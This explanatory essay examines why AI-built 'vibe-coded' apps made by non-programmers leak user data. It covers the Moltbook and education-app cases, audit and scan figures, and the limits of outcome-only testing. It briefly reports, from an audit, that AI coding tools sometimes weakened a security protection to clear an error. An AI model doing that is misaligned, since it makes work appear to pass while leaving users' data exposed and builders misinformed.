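# What the failures of vibe-coded apps show about trusting AI work that people cannot check

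## What is vibe coding, and what can the builder see of the result?

Vibe coding is making software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language and accepting the code the AI writes without reading it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and an experienced programmer, coined the term in a post in February 2025. He described accepting every change his coding tool proposed, pasting in error messages without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug would not go away. The point was to "forget that the code even exists", and he thought the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". People who cannot program have since used it to build online shops, customer databases and booking systems, and some of their apps have exposed users' data to strangers.

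People soon used the name for any programming with an AI's help. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected to this within weeks of Karpathy's post, in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*. He argued that someone who has an AI write code, then reviews it, tests it thoroughly and can explain how it works is simply developing software. His own rule for serious projects is to keep no code that he could not explain to somebody else. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, distinguish the two by who is responsible for the work. In AI-assisted programming the developer still answers for design and code review, whereas a vibe coder sets goals, gives feedback and leaves most of the rest to the AI.

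In practice the line is blurry. In a reply to Willison four days later, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy said that he rarely went all the way and more often still looked at the code. By May 2026, Willison conceded in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026) that the two practices had begun to converge in his own work. Researchers also cannot observe whether anybody read a piece of code, so Deng and colleagues used authorship as a stand-in. They counted an app as vibe-coded if an AI wrote its first saved version and at least 90% of both its later changes and its lines. An app whose programmer read every line and altered none would also meet that definition, so statistics on "vibe-coded apps" probably include some code that a competent person did read.

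Karpathy could have read the code and chose not to, but someone who cannot program does not have that choice. Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, points out that people with no knowledge of programming can use the technique, since it consists of prompting, trying the result and prompting again. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, a lawyer's analysis of the security risks, concludes that people who never deal with the code cannot assess its quality. "Builder" here means the person who prompts the AI and publishes the app, usually someone who cannot program.

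### From a description to a published app

Most such builders use a prompt-to-app platform, a service such as Lovable, Replit or Base44 that turns a written description into a running, published app. Lovable describes the process as "describe, refine, publish" in its *Getting started* guide, and its *Quick start* guide promises a first live app after about ten minutes of work, with nothing to install or configure.

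OpenAI's page about using Lovable includes a sample prompt for a simple appointment-booking app for a small clinic, with a calendar of free times and confirmation emails. Suppose a physiotherapist types it in. Lovable creates a project, generates the code and shows her a working preview in the browser. She books a test appointment and the email arrives, but the calendar offers Sundays, when the clinic is closed. She points this out in a sentence, the AI rewrites part of the code, and the preview changes. After a few more rounds of changes, she clicks "Publish" and the app gets a public web address, which she can send to her patients the same afternoon.

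Everything she contributed concerned something she could see. Replit's *Your first app* teaches beginners to work this way. It tells them to describe one useful outcome, add "observable success criteria", test the result in the preview and ask for one improvement. This is sensible advice for getting a usable calendar, but the clinic prompt doesn't mention who may read the appointments, and clicking through the preview gives her no reason to raise it.

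Professionals make mistakes here too. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report in *Vibe Coding in Practice* on prototypes they built with AI tools. The prototypes looked polished and ready to demonstrate, but security was among the requirements most often missing. The team describes only its own experience and does not claim to have measured how common these problems are. When one prototype failed to display its results, each request for a repair added hundreds of lines of code and left the fault in place. The team solved the problem by reading the code, where they found a simple mismatch between the part in the browser and the part on the server. Lovable also lets the physiotherapist inspect her app's code, but she would not understand it.

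The newest figures on the scale of vibe coding come from Lovable's head of growth. Verna (2026), in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*, reported 1.2 million new projects a week and more than a billion visits a month to apps built on the platform, as of 19 November 2026. Lovable's *Series C* announcement that August counted more than 60 million projects since the company's launch in November 2024. According to Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of its builders hold jobs they class as non-technical. Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, a news report on that study's June figures, cautioned that the usage data are self-reported. Job titles are also a loose guide to skill, and some of the founders and designers in that 80% can surely read code.

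Only some projects become published apps. Deng and colleagues collected 8,695 vibe-coded web apps whose code was public, and found 984 of them, about 11%, running at an address anyone could visit. At that rate, Lovable's builders would put roughly 135,000 new apps online each week. The true number is probably lower, because the researchers had filtered out small and undocumented projects. In an outside count that measured something different, the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with four companies' tools, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). None of these numbers is a reliable total of live apps, but any of them is large enough to matter.

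The kind of software matters as much as the quantity. Lovable lists customer-management systems, HR platforms and online shops among the things people build, and over half of the users who answered its survey said they were building a business. Karpathy's weekend projects mainly put Karpathy himself at risk, but an HR platform holds other people's records, so its flaws can harm them too.

### The parts of a web app, and who may touch the data

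Suppose the physiotherapist now adds accounts so that patients can sign in and see their own appointments. Her app then has several parts, and she has seen only one.

The browser code draws the calendar and the buttons. Each patient's browser downloads this code and runs it on the patient's own device, so the patient can read and alter it. The server is a computer that the platform controls. It sends the confirmation emails, and visitors cannot open the code it runs. The database keeps lasting information in tables, with one row for each appointment that includes a name, a time and perhaps a note about a bad knee. Secret keys are long strings of characters that work as passwords between programs. For example, the server sends one to the email service to show that it may send mail on the clinic's account.

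According to Real Python's *Lovable*, the platform supplies the database, sign-in system, file storage and server functions by default, so the builder does not assemble them. They are built on a foundation developed by Supabase, a company that provides databases for apps. In many such apps, the browser code sends requests directly to the database. When a patient signs in, her browser receives a token, a piece of data that identifies her. The browser code then sends a request for her appointments to the database's web address, along with the token and a "publishable" key that identifies the clinic's project. The database returns the rows and the browser code displays them.

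The publishable key is public by design. Expo's *Using Supabase*, a guide for app developers, explains that anyone who has the address and the key can query the database, and only its access rules keep the data private. Supabase's *Securing your data* says that secret keys bypass those rules and must never appear in browser code. Willison gave newcomers the same warning in 2025 and added that avoiding the mistake requires an understanding of how the code works.

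Access control consists of the rules that determine which user may read or change which data, and the code that enforces them. A sign-in screen establishes who a user is, and access control then determines what that user may do. A database access rule is a condition inside the database that a request must meet before the database returns or changes a row. For the clinic, the rule might be that a patient can read an appointment only if the patient number on that row matches her token. Supabase calls such rules row-level security. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner did not intend to allow.

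Imagine two versions of the clinic's app. In both, the browser code requests only the signed-in patient's appointments, but only one version has the access rule in its database. The two look identical on screen, because each patient sees only her own bookings. If somebody sends the same request with the words "belonging to this patient" removed, the database with the rule still returns only that patient's rows, while the database without it can return the clinic's entire appointment book.

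Supabase's automated checks classify the missing rule as an error. Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public* warns that anyone with the project's address can read, add, change or delete rows in a table without the rule. The danger also depends on a second setting. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that an unprotected table is open to every category of user that has a general permission on it, and some projects grant that permission to all visitors by default.

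The opposite mistake is hard to miss. If someone switches on row-level security but writes no rules, visitors who have not signed in can neither read the table nor write to it. The public calendar goes blank, the physiotherapist complains, and the AI tries again. Her preview therefore reveals a table that is locked too tightly but not one that is left open.

### Two views of the same app

The builder sees the app as screens and buttons, and can do only what the buttons allow. But an outsider with a little technical knowledge can copy a request that the browser sends, change it and send it straight to the server or the database. The *Statement on CVE 2025 48757* (2025) says that researchers did this in March 2025 to Linkable, a site built with Lovable, and that one altered query gave them the data of every user in the site's table.

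Functional correctness, meaning that the app does what was asked when people use it as intended, falls within the builder's view. Much of what keeps patients' data safe does not. For the clinic's app the division looks like this:

| Property | In the builder's view? | How an outsider can test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The calendar shows free times and accepts a booking | Yes | By using the app |
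| The confirmation email arrives | Yes | By using the app |
| A signed-in patient sees her own appointments | Yes | By using the app |
| The same patient cannot fetch other people's appointments | No, since no button offers them | By changing the patient number in a request |
| A stranger without an account cannot read or alter the table | No | By sending a request with only the address and the publishable key |
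| The secret keys stay on the server | No | By searching the downloaded browser code |
| The server refuses a booking that the form would block | No, since the form stops it first | By sending the booking without the form |

The builder has access to the lower rows. The physiotherapist owns the app, and every browser includes tools for watching the app's requests. But she doesn't know that such requests exist or that somebody might change one. Verifying a piece of work means establishing, by inspection, test or proof, that it has a required property. She can verify the calendar by booking an appointment, but to verify the access rule she would have to read it, or know which test to run and what a bad result looks like.

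Her patients see the same screens she does, so they are no more likely to notice the problem, even though the table holds their private details. An app can therefore satisfy its builder and all its users while anyone who sends the right request can read its data.

The wider question is what happens when people deploy work whose important properties they cannot evaluate. It arises whenever someone relies on an AI for a task beyond their competence. It is usually hard to study because nobody later checks whether the work was sound. A security specialist can examine a published app, however, and find what its builder missed.

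## What went wrong in these apps, and how often does it happen?

People with security skills have been examining vibe-coded apps since early 2025, and in at least one case attackers found flaws first. Three apps show what these flaws are like. Several audits and scans give a rough idea of how common they are, but they measure different things, and their percentages range from about 4% to 98%.

### Three apps with hidden flaws

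Leo, the founder of Enrichlead, built the subscription software business with an AI and what he called "zero hand-written code". He could see that the product ran and that he could charge for it. In March 2025 he announced that it was under attack. According to an essay on nmn.gl, the blog of a programmer who sells an AI coding tool, he complained that people were bypassing the subscription, that somebody had used up the allowance on his API keys (secret keys for other companies' services), and that his database contained corrupt data. The essay doesn't name the business, but eChai Ventures' *AI coding*, a reading list for founders, attributes the announcement to Leo of Enrichlead.

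The essay describes only these symptoms, which would fit an app that checked for payment only in its browser code and also kept its secret keys there. The essay mentions no leaked customer records, so the known losses were Leo's own. The attackers found the weaknesses before he did, and he told his followers that the repairs were taking longer than usual because he was "not technical".

Moltbook's failure is much better documented. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, programs that post and reply on behalf of their owners. It became famous within days of its launch in January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, saw a busy site with 1.5 million registered agents. SecurityBrief UK quotes a post in which he said he had not written any of the site's code. Karpathy praised the site publicly, but he could see no more of its database than any other visitor.

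Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found its publishable database key in the browser code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database had no access rules, so it returned a list of agents and their secret keys when the researchers requested one. About 4.75 million records were exposed in the same way. They included 35,000 email addresses, keys that would have let anyone post as any agent, and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained users' OpenAI keys. The researchers could also edit other people's posts, and changed one to prove it. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, discovered the missing rules independently.

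Closing the hole took four rounds of repairs in about three hours. Wiz reported the problem late on 31 January, and Moltbook's team secured three tables, then four more. Wiz then found that strangers could still change posts. After the team blocked that, Wiz found another open table with 29,631 email addresses. The site presumably looked the same to Schlicht after each repair, so he depended on Wiz to tell him whether the repairs were complete.

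Lovable featured the third app, an AI tool for teachers and students, on its Discover page, and it drew more than 100,000 views. In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a tech entrepreneur, found 16 vulnerabilities in it, six of them critical. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, the worst was a reversed access check that blocked signed-in users and gave everyone else full access. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts at institutions such as the University of California, Berkeley. TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* adds that anyone could delete accounts, send bulk emails and grade students' work without signing in. Khan reported his findings to Lovable's support desk, which closed his ticket without replying.

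A check that blocks signed-in users should be easy to notice, because a builder would test the app with such users. Neither The Next Web nor TechRadar explains how the app stayed usable. Perhaps the faulty check applied to requests that the app's ordinary screens rarely made, or the browser code got its data another way.

In all three cases outsiders found the flaws before the builder did. But these cases may not be typical, because a builder who notices an open database table and quietly closes it doesn't make the news. People who run audits and scans choose apps without knowing whether anything is wrong with them, then count the flaws that are still open, so their results don't depend on which flaws were reported.

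The builders' skill is also less certain than the stories suggest. Leo said he was not technical, but Schlicht said he had a vision for Moltbook's technical architecture, which suggests at least some technical knowledge. The reports on the education app do not identify its builder. In all three cases, either no competent person had examined the relevant part of the app, or one had and missed a serious flaw.

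### An audit of 200 live apps

Deng and colleagues made the most careful count. They collected 9,041 open-source vibe-coded applications made with Lovable or Claude Code, a command-line coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. They then randomly selected 200 of the 984 that were live web apps.

The researchers then looked for flaws in several passes. Two AI auditing tools, each run with two different sets of security instructions, examined the code of every app and produced 11,150 reports. Merging duplicates and discarding flaws that an AI had not introduced left 2,125 candidates. Another AI traced whether a visitor's input could reach each weak spot and sent harmless test requests to the live app, which reduced the list to 1,287. Finally, two of the researchers separately reviewed every remaining candidate and counted a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. This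 left 1,186 flaws.

Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one of these flaws, and the median among those affected was six. The two reviewers rated 65.77% of the flaws as high or critical and about 9% as low. Access control failures were the largest group, found in 64% of the apps. Next was injection, in which an app treats a visitor's text as a command or as part of its own code, found in 54%. In a healthcare provider's live app, the team found one flaw that exposed a large amount of customer information and another that gave full control of the server.

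False alarms, a common problem with automated scanners, are probably rare in this list because it had two human reviewers. To check for missed vulnerabilities, the team had two security researchers who had not seen the results audit 20 of the collected projects. They found nothing that the procedure had missed. The procedure also found 95.7% of the known vulnerabilities in a practice app.

The sample is a bigger concern. It includes only projects with some documentation whose owners had put the code on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. These people, especially those who work from a command line, are more likely than the physiotherapist to know how to program. Deng and colleagues report similar results for the Claude Code and Lovable apps, which is somewhat reassuring, but Lovable users who share their code on GitHub may be unusual too. The direction of any bias is unclear. Novices might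 overlook more flaws, but they might also build smaller apps, and in this audit apps with at most 5,000 lines of code averaged about two flaws each, compared with twelve for those with more than 20,000.

Claude Code was also one of the auditing tools, so it was often checking its own work. Using a second tool, GitHub Copilot with an OpenAI model, only partly addresses this concern. With 200 apps, sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 86% to 94%, but that range makes no practical difference.

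The 91.0% figure counts apps with at least one flaw an attacker could exploit. Deng and colleagues did not measure how many apps had been attacked or how many people had lost data. The figure also counts an app with one moderate weakness the same as an app that exposes its customer list.

### How many apps let a stranger read personal data?

Scans of larger numbers of apps come closer to answering this, because they test what a stranger could do. Two employees of Replit, a Lovable competitor, scanned 1,645 apps that Lovable featured on its site. In 170 of them, about 10%, anyone could read information about users. According to Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*, the exposed information included names, financial information and secret keys for AI services. Strangers could have used those keys to run up bills for Lovable's customers.

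Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* reports in its headline that 98% of the apps had flaws, but the details are less alarming. The company, which sells security tools, lists the publishable Supabase key as a high-severity flaw on 308 sites, although that key is public by design. It found 39 sites, under 4% of the total, with tables that anyone holding the key could read in full. Not every site used Supabase, so a fairer denominator might be the 308 sites with a visible key, which would make the rate about 13%.

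The newest scan produced the largest numbers. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* (November 2026) describes a scan by Crissy Field, a German security firm. The firm took 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 34,545 that used Supabase. When it sent read-only requests with each site's publishable key, the database returned records without requiring a login in 24,664 cases, or 71%.

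That 71% probably includes many databases that were working as their owners intended, since a shop wants strangers to see its products and the physiotherapist wants them to see her free appointments. A better measure of leaks is the number of sites where Crissy Field could read email addresses, which was 7,403, or about 21% of those using Supabase, although some organisations publish addresses on purpose. Other exposed data was clearly not meant to be public. One company's database contained more than 1,000 passport records, and a lifestyle forum exposed 80,000 user profiles and over 200,000 chat messages. Lovable replied that the issue reflected a wider problem with how Supabase users set up their databases.

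In an article it contributed to The Hacker News (2026), Red Access said that about 5,000 of the 380,000 publicly accessible assets in its May 2026 scan looked as if they belonged to companies, and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Press accounts differ. Axios reported that about 5,000 of the assets contained sensitive corporate data, and eWeek's *Thousands of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps May Expose Sensitive Medical, Business Data* gave the same number for apps exposing potentially sensitive information. The firm's own account should take precedence. The 40% in some reports is therefore the share of corporate-looking apps that held sensitive data, not the share of all vibe-coded apps. The half a percent obtained by dividing 2,000 by 380,000 is not a reliable leak rate either, because the article does not report a search for sensitive data in the other 375,000 assets.

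Much of what Red Access found was also a different kind of mistake from Moltbook's. Its researchers could see the data just by opening a web address, without altering any requests. Some platforms made new apps public unless the user changed a setting, so employees who had built a tool for their colleagues had in effect published it. Axios opened several of these apps itself and saw, among other things, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. The platforms objected that a public page is not a breach. Replit's chief executive pointed out that users can make an app private with one click, and Base44 said that the owners of two of the apps had deliberately made them public. Base44 and Lovable also complained that Red Access had not given them the addresses, so they could not check its count.

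A builder without any expertise could recognize this mistake if she thought to open her app's address in a browser where she is not signed in. So the Red Access scan is good evidence that people publish things carelessly, but weaker evidence about work they cannot check.

| Source of the figure | Apps in the count | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues | 200 live open-source apps | At least one flaw that two reviewers judged exploitable | 182 (91%) |
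| Deng and colleagues | The same 200 | At least one failure of access control | 64% |
| Semafor, on the Replit employees' scan | 1,645 apps featured by Lovable | Anyone could read users' information | 170 (10%) |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 vibe-coded sites | Tables that anyone could read in full | 39 (4%) |
| Cybernews, on Crissy Field's scan | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | The database returned any record without a login | 24,664 (71%) |
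| Cybernews, on Crissy Field's scan | The same 34,545 | Email addresses were readable | 7,403 (21%) |
| The Hacker News, by Red Access | About 5,000 corporate-looking apps | Sensitive data on the open web | Over 2,000 (about 40%) |

These scans suggest that a stranger could read users' details in somewhere between one in twenty-five and one in five of the apps. That range excludes the Red Access apps, which the firm had picked because they looked corporate. The audit's figure for access control is higher partly because the auditors read the code and could find flaws that a quick request from outside would not reveal. None of the scans used a random sample of apps made by people who cannot program, so nobody knows the rate for that group.

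Most of the groups that counted these failures also benefit from reporting more of them. Wiz and Symbiotic Security sell security products, and Red Access ends its article by offering readers a free audit. Their findings could still be true. Moltbook's team closed the holes that Wiz reported, and reporters have looked at some of the Red Access apps themselves. But commercial interest can affect what a firm decides to call a flaw, as in Symbiotic's 98% figure.

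The Next Web states, without naming the study, that 91.5% of more than 200 vibe-coded apps had a flaw stemming from AI hallucination, meaning that the AI relied on something it had made up. This figure is easy to confuse with the 91.0% from Deng and colleagues, who attributed only 13 of their 1,186 flaws to hallucination. The two results are hard to reconcile, and only Deng and colleagues' result comes with a method that readers can inspect.

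### Compared with what?

Vibe-coded apps may well be less secure than apps written by people, but none of these figures shows it. In a fair test, the same reviewers would use the same tools to examine both vibe-coded apps and human-written apps of similar size, age and purpose. None of the audits and scans above made this comparison.

Deng and colleagues come nearest to comparing these apps with human-written ones. They print their results beside figures from OWASP, which publishes a widely used classification of web security flaws. Access control failures affected 64% of their apps and 3.74% of those in OWASP's data. The team warns against comparing the two directly, since the datasets differ in scope and in how people searched for flaws. Four AI audits of each app, followed by manual review, will probably find far more flaws than the testing behind most industry statistics. Much of the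 seventeen-fold gap might disappear if the team ran the same procedure on human-written projects, such as ones from before 2022.

Professionals left databases open long before AI wrote code. Security Magazine's *50% of global cybersecurity firms host exposed databases* (2022) described a study of 35 multinational security companies and their subsidiaries, more than half of which had databases at risk. Reposify, the firm behind the study, was another vendor, and a multinational has many more systems than a clinic's booking app, so the percentage can't serve as a baseline either. The study does show that exposed databases aren't limited to amateurs using AI.

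In another case, in November 2026, a researcher found the password to a company database inside the Android app of Applebee's, an American restaurant chain. Customers' names, birth dates and phone numbers were readable, and the app had more than a million downloads. TechRadar's *Applebee's forced to fix serious security issue which exposed customer data* also cites a March 2025 analysis of 156,000 iPhone apps, which found that 71% had at least one secret written into their code. Many of those apps must predate vibe coding. The measure is again different, because the analysis counted anything from a harmless key to a database password as a secret.

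Whether vibe-coded apps leave people worse off depends on what the builders would have done otherwise and on how many extra apps get built. Without her vibe-coded booking app, the physiotherapist might have hired a developer, subscribed to a commercial booking service or kept a paper diary, which nobody could read over the internet. Even a good comparison with professionally built apps helps answer the question only if she would have hired a developer, and most small clinics probably would not. And if vibe-coded apps leaked just as often as other apps, a million extra apps would still mean many more leaks.

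### Four candidate causes

These failures could come from the code that the AI writes, the builder's inexperience, the platforms' default settings, or the absence of anyone able to check the result. These causes call for different remedies, so it matters how far the evidence can separate them. The 2025 breach of Tea, an app on which women share information about men they date, is weak evidence on this question because people dispute whether AI-written code played a part.

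The AI's code clearly contributes to the flaws in these apps. Deng and colleagues traced each flaw to the change that introduced it and kept only those that came from an AI, including about 8% that arose when the AI weakened a protection to clear an error. This excluded flaws that people had written, so we cannot tell from their data whether a person given the same request would have done better. They also cite an earlier experiment in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable. However, the researchers in that experiment chose tasks that invite known kinds of flaw, and in ordinary work a developer may catch a bad suggestion before it reaches users. Controlled studies of programmers working with and without an AI are a better way to measure the AI's own effect.

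The nmn.gl essay illustrates the builder's inexperience. Its author looked through an app that a friend had made for teachers and saw that only the browser code restricted access to the administrator's functions. His friend was baffled: "But it works fine! I've been testing it for weeks!" Dor Zvi, Red Access's chief executive, told Axios that his own mother builds with Lovable and that he doubts she will think about which users should have which permissions.

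Inexperienced builders could cause harm by asking for unsafe things or by failing to notice what the AI has left out. There is little sign that unsafe requests are common. Deng and colleagues attributed only 9 flaws to an explicitly insecure instruction. One project's instructions were to disguise a secret key with an ancient cipher, which shifts characters along, to make it safe to include in the shared code. The true number is surely higher, because the team could count only instructions that survived in the projects' files. Still, more than half of the flaws broke a security rule that the request hadn't stated, which fits much better with builders not knowing what to ask for.

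Even experienced developers can build insecure apps. The professionals' prototypes in *Vibe Coding in Practice* often lacked security, and somebody at Applebee's or one of its contractors left a database password in an app used by the public.

Platform defaults are the clearest cause of the exposures that Red Access found, because apps were public until somebody made them private. Defaults also expose data outside vibe coding. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes an app that used Firebase, Google's service for building apps. Firebase's defaults made it easy for anyone to be treated as a signed-in user, and in this app signed-in users had access to the stored data. An independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people.

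The platforms themselves can also have flaws. In April 2026 a researcher revealed that anyone with a free Lovable account could read the source code of other users' public projects, including any database credentials in it. The Next Web reports that he had told the company 48 days earlier, and that Lovable had fixed the flaw for new projects but not for existing ones. Lovable at first called the exposure intentional, then partly apologised later the same day. Even a skilled builder could not have fixed Lovable's system, though one who had kept secret keys out of the code would have exposed less.

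Defaults seem to matter less in the audit of the 200 apps. Deng and colleagues located only 11.38% of the flaws, and only one of the 339 access control failures, in configuration. The rest were in browser or server code. Platform settings may still play a larger role than these figures show, because the audit started from public code and may have missed settings that exist only in a platform's control panel. Deng and colleagues may also have classed a missing database rule as a fault in the server code. Still, the figures suggest that changing a few default settings would leave most of the flaws in place.

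The remaining explanation is that nobody competent checked the code. Deng and colleagues argue that conventional teams also forget plans and write temporary code, but that code review and approval before release catch many of the resulting mistakes. The median time between the first and last saved versions of a vibe-coded project was about eight days, which leaves little time for review, and a novice could not do it anyway. They did not test this explanation. A direct test would assign an expert reviewer to some novice-built apps before publication and not to others, then count the unfixed flaws in each group.

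The cases offer some indirect support. Wiz found Moltbook's missing rules within minutes, and O'Reilly found them independently, so the flaw was not too obscure for a reviewer to catch. Khan thought the education app's inverted check might have gone unnoticed for lack of proper review. Lovable answered that every project comes with a free security scan before publication and that developers decide whether to act on its recommendations, but the person building the app may not understand them. SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak* notes that the company drew criticism for its position.

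People usually lose data only when several of these causes coincide. Moltbook's records would have stayed private if the AI had written the access rules, if the database had blocked strangers by default, or if someone competent had reviewed it before launch, so the case doesn't show which cause mattered most. A safer default would probably not have protected the education app, because it already had an access check. The check was backwards, and someone had to read it or try the app as a stranger to discover that.

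## Why does "the app works" say so little about whether it is safe?

The physiotherapist can show that her app takes bookings by making one, because a single success shows that the feature works when somebody uses it as intended. Showing that the app keeps appointments private is much harder. She would have to know that no request can get another patient's data out of it, including requests that no ordinary patient would send, and even a thousand successful bookings wouldn't show that.

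In their audit of vibe-coded apps, Deng and colleagues found one whose sign-in code looked up the visitor's email address and then signed the visitor in without checking a password. A note in the code said that the password check still had to be added. A builder who tested this page with her own email address and password would have got in, as she expected. A wrong password would also have let her in, but her test would not have shown this unless she thought to try one.

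### Counting what ordinary use leaves out

Suppose the clinic's app has 1,000 patients, each with one private record. (This ignores the physiotherapist's account, which may read every record.) Any patient could request any record, which makes 1,000,000 pairs of patient and record. The app must allow the 1,000 pairs in which the record belongs to the patient and refuse the other 999,000.

Ordinary use tries only the allowed pairs, because the app's buttons offer nothing else. If every patient signs in and finds the right appointment, the patients have tested all 1,000 pairs that the app should allow and none of the 999,000 that it should refuse. An app with no access rule would also pass this test. The imbalance worsens as the app grows, because the number of forbidden pairs increases roughly with the square of the number of patients. With 10,000 patients, there are 10,000 allowed pairs and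 99,990,000 forbidden ones.

A computer making 100 requests a second could try all 999,000 forbidden pairs in under three hours. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* makes the general point that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input, if the set of inputs is finite.

But each pair allows many different requests. An outsider can try to read, change or delete a record. He can ask for one row or the whole table, send an expired token or none, and type code where the app expects a name. Some attacks need several requests in a particular order. The app therefore has to withstand far more than a million different requests, and nobody can list them all in advance.

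### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Computer scientists recognized this problem long before websites existed. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) considers a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit whole numbers, which has 2^54 possible inputs, or about 18 million billion. Testing them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody knew in advance which ones they would ask for.

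A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, seeing only inputs and outputs, can therefore only sample its behavior and may leave whole classes of critical cases untested. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He proposed looking inside the box and reasoning from its structure. In *Structured programming*, a 1969 working paper, he went further and held that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text, which vibe coders, by definition, don't read.

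Dijkstra's argument also applies to features. The physiotherapist's test booking does not prove that every valid booking will succeed, since the calendar might fail on 29 February or for a patient with a very long surname. But a missed fault in a feature matters less than a missed security hole, for two reasons. Her patients will mostly make the same kinds of booking that she tried, so a fault her tests missed will probably affect few of them, whereas an attacker can search for the one request that works. And a patient whose booking fails is likely to complain, unlike one whose record somebody has copied.

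*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this contrast. It describes one run of a program as an endless sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such runs, and a program has the property if all its possible runs are in the set.

A safety property stipulates that some "bad thing" never happens. Formally, P is a safety property if every run σ that violates P has a finite opening stretch, σᵢ, after which no continuation β can put things right:

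σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i ≥ 0 such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

A liveness property stipulates that some "good thing" eventually happens. Here every finite opening stretch α can still turn out well:

for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P.

"Safety" is a technical term here and also covers rules that don't seem to concern harm, such as serving requests in the order they arrive. "No patient ever reads another patient's record" is a safety property. A leak happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can undo it. One observed leak therefore proves that the app lacks the property, but a month without leaks doesn't prove that the app has it, because the property must hold in all possible runs and the month was only part of one. "Every booking request eventually gets a confirmation" is a liveness property. However long a patient has waited, the confirmation email may still arrive, which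 would satisfy the property for that request.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property combines a safety property and a liveness property. A full description of what the clinic's app should do would therefore normally include both. When the physiotherapist tries the preview, she is mostly checking that good things happen.

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that people can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the attack may not have happened yet. He mentions that he had used the same six-character, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that record does not show that the password is safe.

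Herley directs most of his argument at the security profession. If someone warns that an app without a certain protection will be attacked but gives no date, nothing can prove the warning wrong. Security advice therefore tends to accumulate, because new attacks are reasons to add measures, but no evidence can show that an old one is unnecessary. This is a good reason to distrust vague alarm about vibe coding. The objection applies less to the better audits and scans, because they report what an outsider could do to a particular app at a particular time. Someone else could have checked the result by sending the same request.

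### How much should a working app raise anyone's confidence?

Evidence can fall short of proof and still be useful. How useful it is depends on whether secure apps produce it more often than insecure ones do. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of an observation if the app is secure, divided by the probability of the same observation if the app is insecure. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

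odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 30% of apps like the physiotherapist's are secure, and that 95% of both the secure and the insecure apps handle a test booking correctly. The likelihood ratio is 1, so after a successful booking the probability that her app is secure is still 30%. If the two kinds of app handle all ordinary bookings equally well, ten thousand more successes won't change that probability.

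Now suppose a friend who knows something about web apps signs in as one patient and tries to fetch another patient's record. Secure apps always refuse such a request. Say 10% of insecure apps also refuse it, because their flaws are in other places. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 10. The odds that the app is secure rise from 30:70 to 300:70, which is a probability of about 81%. If the app hands over the record, the probability falls to zero.

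| Observation (invented figures) | Probability if secure | Probability if insecure | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the app is secure, starting from 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A test booking works | 95% | 95% | 1 | 30% |
| The app refuses a request for a stranger's record | 100% | 10% | 10 | About 81% |
| The app returns the stranger's record | 0% | 90% | 0 | 0% |

The true share of flawed apps that would pass the friend's test is probably higher than 10%. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, 91% of the apps had an exploitable flaw but only 64% had an access control failure, so about 30% of the flawed apps had no such failure. If all of those apps would have refused the friend's request, a refusal would raise the chance that an app is safe from 30% to only about 59%, though that is still a large increase from one request.

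The likelihood ratio of exactly 1 is also a simplification. A careful developer is more likely to get both the bookings and the access rules right, which would push the ratio above 1. But insecure apps may well work more often on the first attempt, because they have fewer protections that could interfere, and this would lower the ratio. None of the audits and scans measured the ratio for apps made by novices, but both effects seem small compared with a factor of 10.

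The friend also needs some skill to interpret her result. If she mistypes the address, the app will refuse her request whether or not it has an access rule, so she should check that the same request succeeds for her own record. Trying a third patient's record after the second would tell her little more, because the same rule probably handles both. She would learn more by trying to change a record, or by sending a request without signing in.

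Outcome-only feedback means judging or correcting work solely by its visible results, without examining how the AI produced them. The physiotherapist's test booking and her friend's request are both outcome-only feedback, because neither person reads any code. Outcomes can be useful evidence about security, but the physiotherapist learns nothing about it because she checks the wrong ones. The researchers who found Moltbook's open database also worked from outside, by sending requests and looking at the replies.

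Reading the code can still show what no number of requests can. One line can hold the rule that a patient may read a row only if her number is on it, and that rule covers all 999,000 forbidden pairs. But the reader must also confirm that every request goes through the rule. In one of the apps that Deng and colleagues audited, the AI added a key check for a new group of functions but left 11 older ones without it, so someone who read only the check would have found nothing wrong.

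### An experiment that tested for both

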